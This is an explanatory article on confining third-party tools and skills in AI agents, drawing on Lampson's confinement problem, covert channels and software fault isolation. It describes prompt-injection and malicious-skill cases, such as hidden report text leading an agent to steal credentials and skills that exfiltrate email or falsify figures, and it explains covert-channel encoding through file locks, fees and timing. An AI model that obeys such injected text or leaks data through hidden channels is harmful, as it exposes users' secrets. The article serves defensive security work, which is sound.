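# Confinement and software fault isolation as models for sandboxing third-party tools in AI agents

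## How AI agents load and run tools written by strangers

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on the world, for example by opening files, sending email or running commands. The model only produces text. An ordinary program, the agent host, sends text to the model, carries out the actions called for in the model's output and holds the user's credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The host performs each action through a tool, which is a program or service that it runs or contacts.

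Some of an AI agent's tools come from the maker of its host, the larger program that loads them. Many others are third-party tools, which neither the user nor the host's maker wrote, and users find them in public registries much as they find browser extensions. A third-party tool often runs alongside the user's files and credentials. In 1973 Butler Lampson described a similar problem in computer security, the difficulty of stopping a borrowed program from leaking the data it is given (the confinement problem). Software fault isolation, a technique from 1993, keeps untrusted code separate from the rest of the program that contains it. The untrusted code that a host loads is the guest, which for an AI agent is usually a third-party tool.

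For example, a small law office might run an agent host on a desktop computer that holds a folder of confidential contracts. The host also stores an email token, a string that lets any program holding it read and send mail from the office's account. A lawyer who wants a list of renewal dates installs a tool, written by a stranger, that turns a contract into a table of parties, dates and sums. The tool needs access only to the text of one contract at a time, not to the rest of the folder, the email token or the internet.

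### The tool loop

The model, the host and the tool take turns in a loop, which Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, set out in detail. In the law office it would run as follows:

1. The host gives the model the lawyer's question together with the name of each available tool, a description in ordinary language and the format of its arguments.
2. The model outputs a structured request, commonly in JSON (a text format for data). The request contains the name of the contract tool and the location of one contract.
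3. An interpreter inside the host reads the request and makes the call.
4. The host adds the tool's reply to the model's input and runs the model again.
5. The model either outputs another request or writes its answer to the lawyer.

The interpreter, rather than the model, runs each tool, and it is an ordinary, deterministic program. Every tool call passes through it, so the host's maker can add a security check there that does not depend on the model's judgment.

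Tool descriptions are a weak spot because the model relies on them to choose a tool, and their authors may be careless or dishonest. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description says it writes content to a file. The code does this, but first it sends the tool's name and the length of the content to a metrics service. This may be harmless for an open-source project, but it may be a leak if the tool is used on a company's private code. Neither the model nor the host can detect this from the description.

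### The Model Context Protocol

Many agent hosts discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, even when it runs on the user's own computer. The host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a definition includes a unique name, a description and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool expects. To call a tool, the host sends a `tools/call` request.

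According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions and the opening handshake, so each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that needs to connect one call with the next issues an identifier, called a handle, which the host sends back as an ordinary tool argument. If the contract tool worked through a long document in several calls, the host would return the handle each time. The protocol's specification also allows a server to change its list of tools over time.

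MCP makes it easy to connect an agent to a stranger's tool. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of MCP servers in public registries in the tens of thousands. It argues that the protocol has turned tool integration into a supply-chain problem, because the tools are now separate products from different authors, some of them untrustworthy.

### Local programs, remote servers and skills

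A third-party tool's access depends on the form it comes in. A local tool is a program on the user's computer. Its author typically distributes it through npm or pip, the usual package managers for JavaScript and Python. The host starts the program and exchanges messages with it through a pipe, a channel between two programs on one machine. By default, the operating system gives the program the same rights as the account that started it. The contract tool could therefore open every contract in the folder and connect to any internet address. It could also read the email token if the host keeps the token in a file the account can open.

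Chen and colleagues illustrate how far these rights extend. In their scenario, a developer asks an agent to summarize recent reports about a software project, and one report contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The developer's account already permits each step, so the agent doesn't have to break into anything, and the tool calls look legitimate in the logs.

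A remote tool runs on a server that someone else operates. Its code cannot open files on the lawyer's computer, so the host has to send the text of the contract with the call. The operator then has a copy, and nothing the office installs on its own machine can control what happens to it. The office also cannot be sure that the tool will stay the same from one day to the next. *Why MCP security is different* points out that a remote operator can change a tool's description at any time, while a local package changes only when the user installs an update. Users can inspect the changes when they update, though few do.

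The third form, the skill, is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Its main file, SKILL.md, starts with the skill's name and when to use it, followed by instructions that may include commands or code (*SkillScreen*, 2026). Any scripts run on the user's machine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it the local user's full privileges, with minimal scrutiny.

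Unlike a program, the written part of a skill has no access rights, but once it is in the model's input, the model may follow it and request any tool that the host offers. Suppose the contract tool were a skill with a page of directions for laying out the table. One more line on that page could direct the agent to email each contract to an outside address. The host would send those emails with its own email tool and token. Sandboxing the stranger's code would not prevent this, because the stranger would have supplied only text.

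### How common malicious skills are

Researchers and security companies counted malicious skills several times in 2026, and their results differ widely. The highest share comes from VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covered 35,878 skills submitted to the service and classed 6,637 of them (18.5%) as malicious. This share is a poor guide to what a user would meet in a marketplace, since submitted files are not a random sample and people may be more likely to submit a skill that already looks suspicious. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language, which suggests that a defense aimed only at code would miss the payload in most of them.

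Liu and colleagues instead started with the two largest community registries in full, collecting 98,380 skills in January 2026. They searched these for suspicious patterns, using a language model to examine the written instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and recorded its behavior. Of the candidates, 762 set off at least one alarm. Two researchers reviewed these independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. A single actor accounted for more than half of the malicious skills. Here too, most of the harm was in the text, with 84% of the 632 labeled vulnerabilities found in SKILL.md files.

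The 0.16% figure is a lower bound, and the true rate is probably well above it. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, they judged 1.9% to be attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 malicious skills, enough to raise the confirmed total by about half. Another 93% of the sample contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds.

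The security company ESET found a figure of the same order in a much larger collection. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that of roughly 900,000 skills, ESET flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000, or about one in 300, as directly malicious.

A skill that passes a security check at installation may become malicious later. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign that the security firm Zenity Labs had uncovered. The attackers published harmless copies of existing skills, waited for the download counts to rise, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, including repeat installs by the same user.

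All these counts are about bad intent. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates intent from exposure, meaning how much a skill could do if something went wrong. A contract tool with access to the whole folder and the email account is a hazard even if its author is honest, because a programming error or a later update could expose everything it can reach. Restricting a tool's access reduces this exposure whether or not the author is honest.

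### What the author of the contract tool could gain

**Leaking** data is the most obvious motive. The contracts contain prices, names and terms that a competitor or counterparty might pay for, and the email token would give access to all of the office's email. In February 2026 VirusTotal described a real skill that fetched weather data but also sent out the contents of the file where users commonly keep their secret keys. A later skill, for sending sales emails, directed the agent to copy every message and a research spreadsheet to an outside address.

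**Damage** is a less direct way to make money, but a tool's author could encrypt the contract folder and demand payment for the key. Liu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Cato CTRL, a security research group, delivered ransomware through a skill. Damage can also be accidental, as when a badly written tool overwrites the contract it was supposed to read.

**Misleading** the user requires the least access. The contract tool could report a renewal date one month late, or leave a penalty clause out of the table, to benefit the other party. One skill in VirusTotal's collection looked up World Health Organization statistics and instructed the agent to always report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. A tool can do this even in a perfect sandbox, with no network and no access to other files, because the false figure is in the output that the user asked for.

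### Policy and trusted computing base

Before restricting a guest, someone has to decide what it may do and record that decision in a set of rules, called a policy. A suitable policy for the contract tool lets it read only the contract named in the call and return a table, and forbids it to write files or contact any outside address.

Most tools are harder to describe. Adam and colleagues asked an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and then publish the project online. The file contained a private key, and they observed that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, could publish the key along with everything else. Each tool worked as described. A rule against all publishing would have prevented the leak, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing the task, and users tend to switch such rules off. A workable policy for tools of this kind has to depend on the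 context of the call.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the law office wants a guarantee that the contract tool sends no data out, the trusted computing base includes the operating system, the host's interpreter and whatever mechanism blocks network access. If the office runs the tool with no restrictions, the tool's own code becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the guarantee depends on trusting an unknown author.

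The model may also belong to the trusted computing base if the office relies on it to avoid harmful calls. Adam and colleagues advise against this and treat both the model and the tool server as untrusted. Models behave inconsistently and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction. Their design relies instead on the user's policy, a modified host program that enforces it and a sandbox library inside the tool. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine running the tool.

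## The confinement problem: stopping a borrowed program from leaking data

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a program, the customer, that borrows another program, the service. The service's owner may want to see the customer's data. In the law office, the agent host is the customer, the contract tool is the service, and the stranger who wrote the tool is the owner. Confining the tool means keeping it from passing the contract to anyone except the host that called it.

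Lampson assumed that ordinary access control already works, so the service can read only what the customer has granted it. (The service also needs protection from the customer, but Lampson sets this aside.) The service can still do its job badly or leak data. If the contract tool reports a renewal date one month late, the lawyer can compare the table with the contract and use the difference to claim compensation. A leak generally leaves no such evidence, because the table is correct and the contract is unchanged. The office might suspect a leak only when a competitor makes an unusually well-judged offer, and even then nothing would link the leak to the tool.

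Lampson saw no general technical remedy for wrong answers short of certifying the program, but thought technical safeguards could prevent leaks. These safeguards had to work for any program, even if no one had first shown it to be trustworthy. Lampson accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement. The law office would likewise have to accept that a trustworthy tool may fail because it tries to write a log file.

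### Seven leaks

Lampson listed seven possible leaks. Several of them need a receiver on the same machine. This was easy to arrange in 1973, when many users shared one computer. The contract tool's author has no account on the law office's desktop, so the receiver would have to be another program. Suppose the office has also installed a currency converter by the same author. The converter is allowed to connect to the internet to fetch exchange rates, but it cannot read contracts.

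| No. | Leak in Lampson's note | The same leak from the contract tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service remembers the data until its owner calls it. | A tool server that runs all day stores each contract and hands the collection over when the converter calls it. |
| 1 | The service writes to a permanent file in its owner's directory. | The tool saves the contract in a folder that the converter can read. |
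| 2 | The service creates a temporary file, which its owner reads before the file disappears. | The converter checks the temporary folder every second and copies the tool's working file. |
| 3 | The service sends a message to a process that its owner controls. | The tool sends the text to the converter, or directly to an internet address. |
| 4 | The service encodes data in its bill. | The tool charges a metered fee and chooses the last digits to carry data. |
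| 5 | The service locks and unlocks files that its owner can test. | The tool opens and closes shared files, and the converter checks which ones are in use. |
| 6 | The service varies its use of the processor and disk, and its owner measures the effect. | The tool alternates between heavy computing and idling while the converter times its own work. |

The bill is a legitimate channel, an output the service is supposed to produce. The load on the machine is a covert channel, a path nobody intended for communication. Lampson classed the other five leaks as misuse of storage, in which the service changes something an unconfined program can later read.

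The bill is hard to confine because the program's owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that a strict format could reduce the hidden data to a few bits or tens of bits per bill. Data can also leak when the owner pays for the computing. If the contract tool queried a language model through its author's account, the number of queries on the author's monthly statement could carry data. Lampson's remedy was to have the customer pay for the resources.

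### Sending a bit with file locks

The file-lock leak works even if the contract tool is only allowed to read shared files. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. If the contract tool has such a file open, the converter's attempt to open it for writing fails, and the converter can infer that the file is in use. The contract tool can therefore send a 1 by keeping the file open and a 0 by keeping it closed.

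Lampson's procedure uses three files, called `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`. To send one bit:

1. The contract tool opens `data` to send a 1, or makes sure it is closed to send a 0. It then opens `sendclock` to show that the bit is ready.
2. The converter, which has been testing `sendclock` repeatedly, finds it in use. It tests `data`, records the bit and opens `receiveclock` to confirm.
3. The contract tool finds `receiveclock` in use and closes `sendclock`.
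4. The converter finds `sendclock` free and closes `receiveclock`.
5. The contract tool finds `receiveclock` free and starts on the next bit.

The letter A, which computers usually store as 01000001, takes eight rounds. The two clock files keep the programs synchronized at any speed. Without them, the converter could not distinguish the five zeros in the middle of this code from a single zero.

The operating system can close this leak by making a private copy. When the converter tries to write to a file that the contract tool is reading, the tool continues with the copy and the converter proceeds, unable to detect that the file was open. Lampson thought such fixes were fairly straightforward, and that the main difficulty was finding every kind of storage that needed one.

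### Lampson's rules

A confined program must have **no memory** between calls. Otherwise, it could collect data and return it when its owner next calls it. To apply the rule, the law office's host would start a fresh copy of the contract tool for each contract and delete whatever the old copy had written. This would slow the tool's start and discard any work worth reusing. MCP's removal of sessions does not enforce the rule, because a server program can still store whatever it receives. A tool could also hide part of one contract in a handle and recover it in a later call. The office cannot enforce the rule on a remote tool.

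**Total isolation** means a confined program makes no calls on any other program. Together with the ban on memory, this is enough to ensure confinement, but Lampson considered it quite impractical. It rules out requests to the operating system, since even opening a file can leak data through a lock. It also rules out work the operating system does for the program without being asked, such as fetching memory from disk and sharing out processor time. Under this rule, the contract tool could not open the contract and could hardly run at all.

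Under the **transitivity** rule, a confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. This prevents the contract tool from leaking the text through an unconfined helper program. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

The rule is hardest to satisfy when a tool depends on an outside service. The contract tool might send scanned pages to a text-recognition service on another company's server. The law office cannot confine that server, so it has to trust the operator or block the call. If it blocks the call, the tool can no longer read scanned contracts.

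**Masking** deals with the bill and the load by requiring the caller to determine everything that the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Lampson admitted that it seems absurd for customers to set their own bills, but noted that companies already do this with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the sum, and the vendor may refuse the order. If the contract tool's author charged two cents a page, the host could calculate a fee of 40 cents for a 20-page contract. Any refusal would have to come before the tool reads the contract, because a later refusal could leak one bit of information about it.

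The drawback of masking is that the fee cannot depend on information available only to the tool, such as how difficult a document was to process. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a service whose billing routine is inside a proprietary program that the customer can neither run nor inspect. The customer can check only that the bill looks plausible, which leaves room to hide data in it.

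**Enforcement** is the operating system's part in masking. The system must make the program's effect on the machine match what the caller specified, for example by slowing the program down or adding otherwise useless disk activity. If the law office specified ten seconds of steady work for every contract, even a one-page contract would occupy the machine for ten seconds.

### How much can a channel carry?

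Lampson expected enforcement to be demanding, and he offered customers who can tolerate some leakage the less demanding alternative of limiting the capacity of the covert channels. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) defined capacity as the highest error-free rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information. The measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected to formal models of secure computers.

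For a tool, counting bits per call is often simpler. If the tool can freely choose among N outputs that the receiver can tell apart, one call carries up to log2(N) bits. A fee between $0.00 and $10.23 has 1,024 possible values in whole cents, so it carries log2(1024) = 10 bits. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 26 calls (256 / 10, rounded up). A contract price of up to a million dollars, in whole dollars, fits in 20 bits and would leak in two calls.

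Response time works the same way. Suppose the contract tool can finish at any tenth of a second from 0.1 to 6.4 seconds, and the converter can measure this accurately. Each call then has 64 possible response times and can carry 6 bits. If the host pads every call to 6.4 seconds, only one response time is possible and the channel carries log2(1) = 0 bits.

| Channel | Distinguishable values | Bits per call | Calls to leak a 256-bit key |
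|---|---|---|---|
| Fee in whole cents, up to $10.23 | 1,024 | 10 | 26 |
| Fee in four price bands | 4 | 2 | 128 |
| Fee calculated by the host | 1 | 0 | No leak |
| Response time without padding | 64 | 6 | 43 |
| Response time padded to 3.2 or 6.4 seconds | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| Response time padded to 6.4 seconds | 1 | 0 | No leak |

A tool can use several channels at once. The unrestricted fee and the unpadded response time together carry 16 bits a call, enough to leak the key in 16 calls.

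Full padding makes every call as slow as the slowest one, and it has to cover everything the receiver can observe. If the host only holds back the reply, the converter may still notice the processor becoming idle when the contract tool finishes, so the host would have to keep the processor busy until the deadline. Random delays add less overhead, but Metere (2026) notes in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that they only reduce a timing channel's capacity, whereas releasing messages at a fixed pace closes it.

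Random delays add noise, but a sender can overcome it by repeating the data or using a more efficient code. Lampson observed that a program can leak data reliably if it has any effect on the system, however small. If noise flips a quarter of the bits in a one-bit channel, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits per use. Sending the 256-bit key then takes about 1,360 uses instead of 256.

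*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) gives an example of an even slower channel. It delivers one bit about every 17 minutes, and each bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. A spy who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question can be 99% confident of it after about five hours.

### When is a slow leak acceptable?

The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, described channels slower than one bit per second as "acceptable in most application environments". At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes. Proctor and Neumann thought this tolerance reflected the state of the art more than real safety, since nobody knew how to build a practical system without covert channels. They accepted slow channels mainly where the data would stop being secret before it had fully leaked. A law office applying the same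 test might tolerate a slow channel for a bid that becomes public on Friday, but not for terms that must stay confidential for years.

A limit on capacity at least caps the total leak at the capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt argues that this cap may be a poor measure of the harm. If the sender and receiver both know which fact would do the most damage, the sender can use the whole capacity for that fact. For example, the tool could send one bit telling the other side of a negotiation whether the client would accept a lower price, by making the fee an odd or even number of cents.

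Schroeder de Witt contrasts reasoning agents with ordinary programs, which would not favor the most damaging fact when leaking data. The contrast seems too sharp, because someone writing a malicious program can choose that fact in advance and write code to look for it. A tool containing a language model could go further and find the damaging fact in a kind of contract its developer never anticipated. Limiting such a tool to 10 bits per call offers little protection when the secret is a yes or a no, but more when the harm would come from leaking the full text of a long contract.

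### Lipner's reply and the cost of closing timing channels

Steven Lipner responded to Lampson in 1975 with *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner thought confinement shared an aim with the rules that military computers apply to classified data. One of these rules, the star property, prevents a program that reads secret data from writing to a less secret place. If the law office's computer labeled every file and applied this rule, the contract tool could not write to a folder that the converter can read.

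Lipner concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with minimal effect on efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". One possible approach was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, so that it cannot time anything else. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also judge time without the system. The currency converter can similarly get the time from an internet server.

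Lipner had suggested that a different rule, the high-water mark, would also close storage channels. This rule gives a new file the same classification as the most secret file its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied that the rule can itself create a channel. If other programs can detect that a file exists, even without being able to read it, a program can send them a 10-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files. The contract tool could do this with the number of working files it leaves in a folder.

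Work on Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, supports Lipner's view of the costs. In *Covert Channel Analysis*, Loepere (1984) describes a storage channel in which one program either fills a shared disk or leaves a little space free, and another tests whether the disk is full. Giving each program a fixed share of the disk closes the channel. Loepere's main timing channel uses page faults, which occur when a program needs data that the system must first fetch into memory. One program causes many page faults, and another detects that its own take longer. Page faults are so common in normal use that a log of them would not reveal the misuse.

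A recollection on Multicians, a website about the history of Multics, describes what closing such channels would have required. The virtual memory system would have needed extra bookkeeping and disk reads. The scheduler would have had to reserve processor time for programs handling more secret data, and leave the processor idle when they did not use it. On the law office's desktop, this would mean reserving processor time for the contract tool even on days when nobody opens a contract.

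Gligor later wrote that storage and timing channels have no fundamental difference in theory, and he kept the distinction only for consistency with the Orange Book. In the file-lock leak, for example, the contract tool and the converter could drop the two clock files and agree to exchange one bit at the start of every second. That would turn a storage channel into a timing channel, although the bit would still travel through the same file. The classification could affect how closely a system was examined because, according to Proctor and Neumann, the Orange Book's class B2 restricted only storage channels, and restrictions on timing channels began with the stricter class B3.

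Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that "covert channel" now covers both storage and timing channels, whereas Lampson used the term for neither storage nor legitimate channels. Concealing data in a legitimate output, such as a bill, is now called information hiding.

### Agent sandboxing as confinement

Several authors in 2026 apply Lampson's problem directly to AI agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats running an agent in a container or a small virtual machine as a case of the confinement problem, and finds that such sandboxes enclose the whole agent but add no protection inside it. In the law office, a container around the agent host could hold the contract tool, the contract folder and the email token. The container would limit damage to the rest of the computer, but confining the tool requires a boundary between the tool and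 the agent host.

Li and colleagues also draw attention to the agent's own memory. Coding agents keep notes and reload them in later sessions. Even if the host starts a fresh copy of the contract tool for every call, details of a contract may remain in the agent's notes and reach the currency converter the following week.

Metere uses the phrase "the classical confinement problem" for the messages that an agent sends to permitted destinations, which can hide data in invisible characters or in the order of fields. Metere aims to measure the remaining capacity for leaks and keep it low, as in Lampson's easier alternative. The capacity cannot be reduced to zero, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

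Designers differ on whether to include covert channels in their threat models. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the timing, frequency and size of an agent's requests among the threats to their proposed operating system, which would pad messages and control their pace. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agent code on Linux, leaves side channels out of scope.

Leaving covert channels out is reasonable while easier routes remain open. To send data through the load on the machine, an attacker needs a second program running at the same time and must accept a slow transfer, whereas the malicious skills described earlier sent their data over the internet or by email. But covert channels are also a practical concern. Millen reports that for years nobody answered the question of whether anyone had maliciously tried to exploit one, until Bob Morris said "Yes" at a workshop. They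 also become more attractive to attackers once a sandbox blocks access to the network and file system.

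## Software fault isolation: fencing untrusted code inside a larger program

A container around the law office's agent host doesn't separate the contract tool from the email token, because both are inside it. The usual way to separate two programs is to run each as its own process, with its own address space (set of memory addresses). The processor then stops either program from touching the other's memory, but every call between them has to pass through the operating system. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) puts the overhead of such a call at 100 to 1,000 times that of an ordinary call inside one program.

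Many software makers avoided this overhead by loading other companies' code directly into their own programs. In the desktop publishing program Quark Xpress, for example, bugs in purchased extensions could corrupt the program's internal data, and users could not tell whose code was at fault.

Software fault isolation (SFI) also keeps the guest inside the host's process, but the guest's machine code contains extra instructions that prevent it from writing or jumping outside its region of memory. If the law office's agent host loaded the contract tool this way, only the tool's code would contain the extra instructions, so the host's code would still run at full speed.

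### Fault domains and segments

The guest's region is called its fault domain. It has two segments, one for the guest's code and one for its data. All addresses in a segment begin with the same bits, called the segment identifier. Suppose addresses are 32 bits long, written as eight hexadecimal digits after the prefix 0x, and the contract tool's data segment has the identifier 0x12. The 16 MB segment then runs from 0x12000000 to 0x12FFFFFF, and the first two digits after the prefix show whether an address belongs to it. The code is in a different segment, say 0x20, so the tool cannot rewrite its own instructions.

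Many instructions need no guard, because their target is fixed in the code and a program can check it in advance. Writes and jumps are unsafe when they take their target from a register, one of the processor's small internal storage slots, because the register's value may not be known until the code runs. Wahbe and colleagues describe two ways to guard these instructions.

**Segment matching** inserts four instructions that compare the target's identifier with the correct one and stop the guest if they differ, so a developer can see exactly which instruction went wrong.

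**Address sandboxing** needs only two inserted instructions because it does not look for errors. It overwrites the identifier with the correct one, whatever was there before. Suppose the host keeps its list of approved email recipients at 0x7F00A010, and the contract tool tries to write to that address:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear the top byte: 0x7F00A010 AND 0x00FFFFFF | 0x0000A010 |
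| 2 | Insert the identifier: 0x0000A010 OR 0x12000000 | 0x1200A010 |
| 3 | Write to the resulting address | The tool changes its own memory |

The list of recipients does not change. The tool may have damaged its own data and could crash or return a wrong table. A correct, non-malicious tool never attempts to write to the list. If an address is already inside the segment, the two inserted instructions leave it unchanged.

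### Why skipping a guard does not help

A malicious tool could try to jump past the inserted instructions. This would work if the write took its address from an ordinary register, because the tool could put 0x7F00A010 in that register and jump straight to step 3.

SFI prevents this with dedicated registers, which only the inserted instructions may change. Step 1 puts its result in a dedicated register, and steps 2 and 3 use that register. If the register still holds 0x12004000 from an earlier write when the tool jumps directly to step 2, inserting the identifier 0x12 again does not change the address, so the tool writes inside its own segment. Jumping to step 3 has the same result. The register holds an address outside the segment only between steps 1 and 2, and step 2 always follows step 1.

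Address sandboxing takes up five registers. The processors that Wahbe and colleagues used had at least 32, and programs on one of their test machines ran only 0.4% slower on average without those five.

Some instructions write to an address a small fixed distance from the one in a register. Guarding the sum would take a third inserted instruction, so SFI guards only the register and surrounds each segment with guard zones, which are ranges of addresses with no memory mapped to them. If the register holds 0x12FFFFF0 and the instruction adds 0x20, the target is 0x13000010, just past the end of the segment. This address is in a guard zone, so the hardware stops the write.

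### Calls and system calls

A guest needs some way to call code outside its fault domain, and the only one is a jump table, a list of approved entry points stored in the guest's read-only code segment. Each entry leads to a stub, a short piece of trusted code that copies the arguments across, saves the caller's registers and switches to a separate stack (the memory that tracks calls in progress). The host can also set a timer to interrupt a guest that never returns.

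Fencing memory does not restrict the guest's requests to the operating system. Because the contract tool runs in the host's process, the operating system would treat its request to delete a file as the host's own. Wahbe and colleagues therefore replaced each direct system call in the guest with a call to trusted arbitration code, which checks whether the request is allowed. For the contract tool, this code would enforce the law office's policy.

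### The verifier

In the 1993 prototype, a modified compiler inserted the guards. The law office cannot rely on the compiler if the stranger who wrote the tool also compiled it. So a separate program, the verifier, checks the machine code when the host loads it and rejects the tool if any guard is missing or wrong.

A jump may start execution at any instruction, so the verifier finds every instruction that changes a dedicated register. From each one, it follows the code to the next write or jump that uses the register, or to the point where execution might go elsewhere, and checks that the register holds a valid address by then. The verifier may reject some harmless programs, but it should never accept an unsafe one.

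The x86 processors in most PCs made this harder because their instructions vary in length. A jump into the middle of one instruction can make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction, which the verifier never examined. PittSFIeld, which McCamant and Morrisett presented in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* in 2006, solves this by dividing the code into 16-byte chunks and forcing every jump to land at the start of one. Each guard shares a chunk with the write it protects, so no jump can skip the guard and reach the write, and PittSFIeld does not need the dedicated registers. Padding the chunks makes programs 1.6 to 2 times as large.

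McCamant and Morrisett also showed why trusting a compiler is unwise. Two earlier SFI tools, MiSFIT and SASI, relied on compiled code always keeping its stack in the permitted region. But a C function of a few lines could move the stack in small steps to almost any address and overwrite what was there. PittSFIeld's verifier has about 500 lines of code, not counting the disassembler that decodes the instructions, and a machine-checked proof shows that the method is sound.

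A verifier removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, which *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) presents as a main advantage of SFI. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, has more than two million lines of code and hundreds of known bugs that produce incorrect machine code. The core of Yedidia's verifier has 300 lines, although it relies on a larger disassembler. An error in the verifier would still let unsafe code through, and *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) is part of the continuing effort to rule out such errors by proof.

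### What SFI costs

Google's Native Client brought SFI to browser plug-ins. *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures* (Sehr, Muth and colleagues, 2010) extended it to ARM and 64-bit x86 processors. Yedidia's Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) is for 64-bit ARM processors, which are now common in laptops and cloud servers. The systems ran different benchmark programs, so the figures below show the rough size of the overhead but can't be used to rank the systems.

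| System | Test machine | Operations guarded | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFI (1993) | DECstation 5000/240, 40 MHz | Writes, jumps | 4.3% |
| Original SFI (1993) | DEC Alpha 400, 160 MHz | Writes, jumps | 4.3% |
| PittSFIeld (2006) | Pentium 4, 3.06 GHz | Writes, jumps | 21% |
| Native Client (2010) | ARM Cortex-A9, 1 GHz | Writes, jumps | About 5% |
| Native Client (2010) | Intel Core 2 Quad, 2.4 GHz | Writes, jumps | 7% |
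| LFI (2024) | Apple M1, 3.2 GHz | Reads, writes, jumps | 6.4% |
| LFI (2024) | Google Cloud T2A, 3.0 GHz | Reads, writes, jumps | 7.3% |

Native Client's 7% slowdown on the Intel machine was relative to ordinary 64-bit programs. Compared with the faster of the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of each program, the slowdown was about 15%.

In return, calls between host and guest become much faster. In 1993, a call into another fault domain took 1.11 microseconds on the DECstation and 0.75 on the Alpha, while sending one byte to another process and back took 205 and 228 microseconds. Wahbe and colleagues also tested the POSTGRES database with user-written functions as the guest. SFI slowed the most demanding query, which made 1.4 million calls between fault domains, by 5.7%, compared with an estimated 31.9% for separate processes.

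Wahbe and colleagues give a formula for the share of running time that SFI saves compared with separate processes:

savings = (1 − r) × t_c − h × t_d

Here t_c is the share of time spent on calls between processes, t_d is the share spent in guest code, h is the slowdown from the guards, and r is the time an SFI call takes divided by the time a call between processes takes. With the DECstation's figures, h is 0.043 and r is about 0.005 (1.11 / 205), so SFI saves about 6% of the running time of a program that spends 10% of its time on calls and 90% in guest code.

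By contrast, the host calls the contract tool once per contract and runs the language model between calls, so t_c is close to zero and the formula gives a small loss. Fast calls are therefore a weak reason to use SFI for such a tool. A better reason is that a new sandbox can start very quickly, as in WebAssembly.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a portable format for compiled programs, designed for web browsers and now also common on servers. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used implementations of SFI.

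A Wasm program, or module, keeps its data in a linear memory, an array of bytes that starts at position zero. Its instructions give positions in this array instead of real addresses, and an engine on the user's machine translates them. Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Segue & ColorGuard*, explain how engines usually avoid checking each position:

1. The engine sets aside 4 GB of addresses for the linear memory, followed by a 4 GB guard region with no memory behind it.
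2. Each read or write gives two 32-bit numbers, and the engine adds them. The sum is always less than 2^33, or 8 GB.
3. The engine adds the sum to the address where the linear memory starts.
4. The result is either in the linear memory or in the guard region, where the hardware stops the program.

This isolation covers reads as well as writes. If the contract tool were a Wasm module, none of its read instructions could access the email token's address. It would also have to open files through the engine, where the host could apply its policy.

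Lampson's rule against keeping memory between calls requires a fresh copy of the contract tool for each contract. Wasmtime, a widely used engine, can create a sandbox in about 5 microseconds, so the sandbox itself adds almost no time. The tool may still need time to load its own data.

Wasm has two weaknesses compared with the original technique. Most engines don't verify the finished machine code, so their compiler stays in the trusted computing base. Wasm programs also tend to run more slowly. On seven benchmarks, Yedidia measured slowdowns of at least 15% for Wasm and 6% to 7% for LFI.

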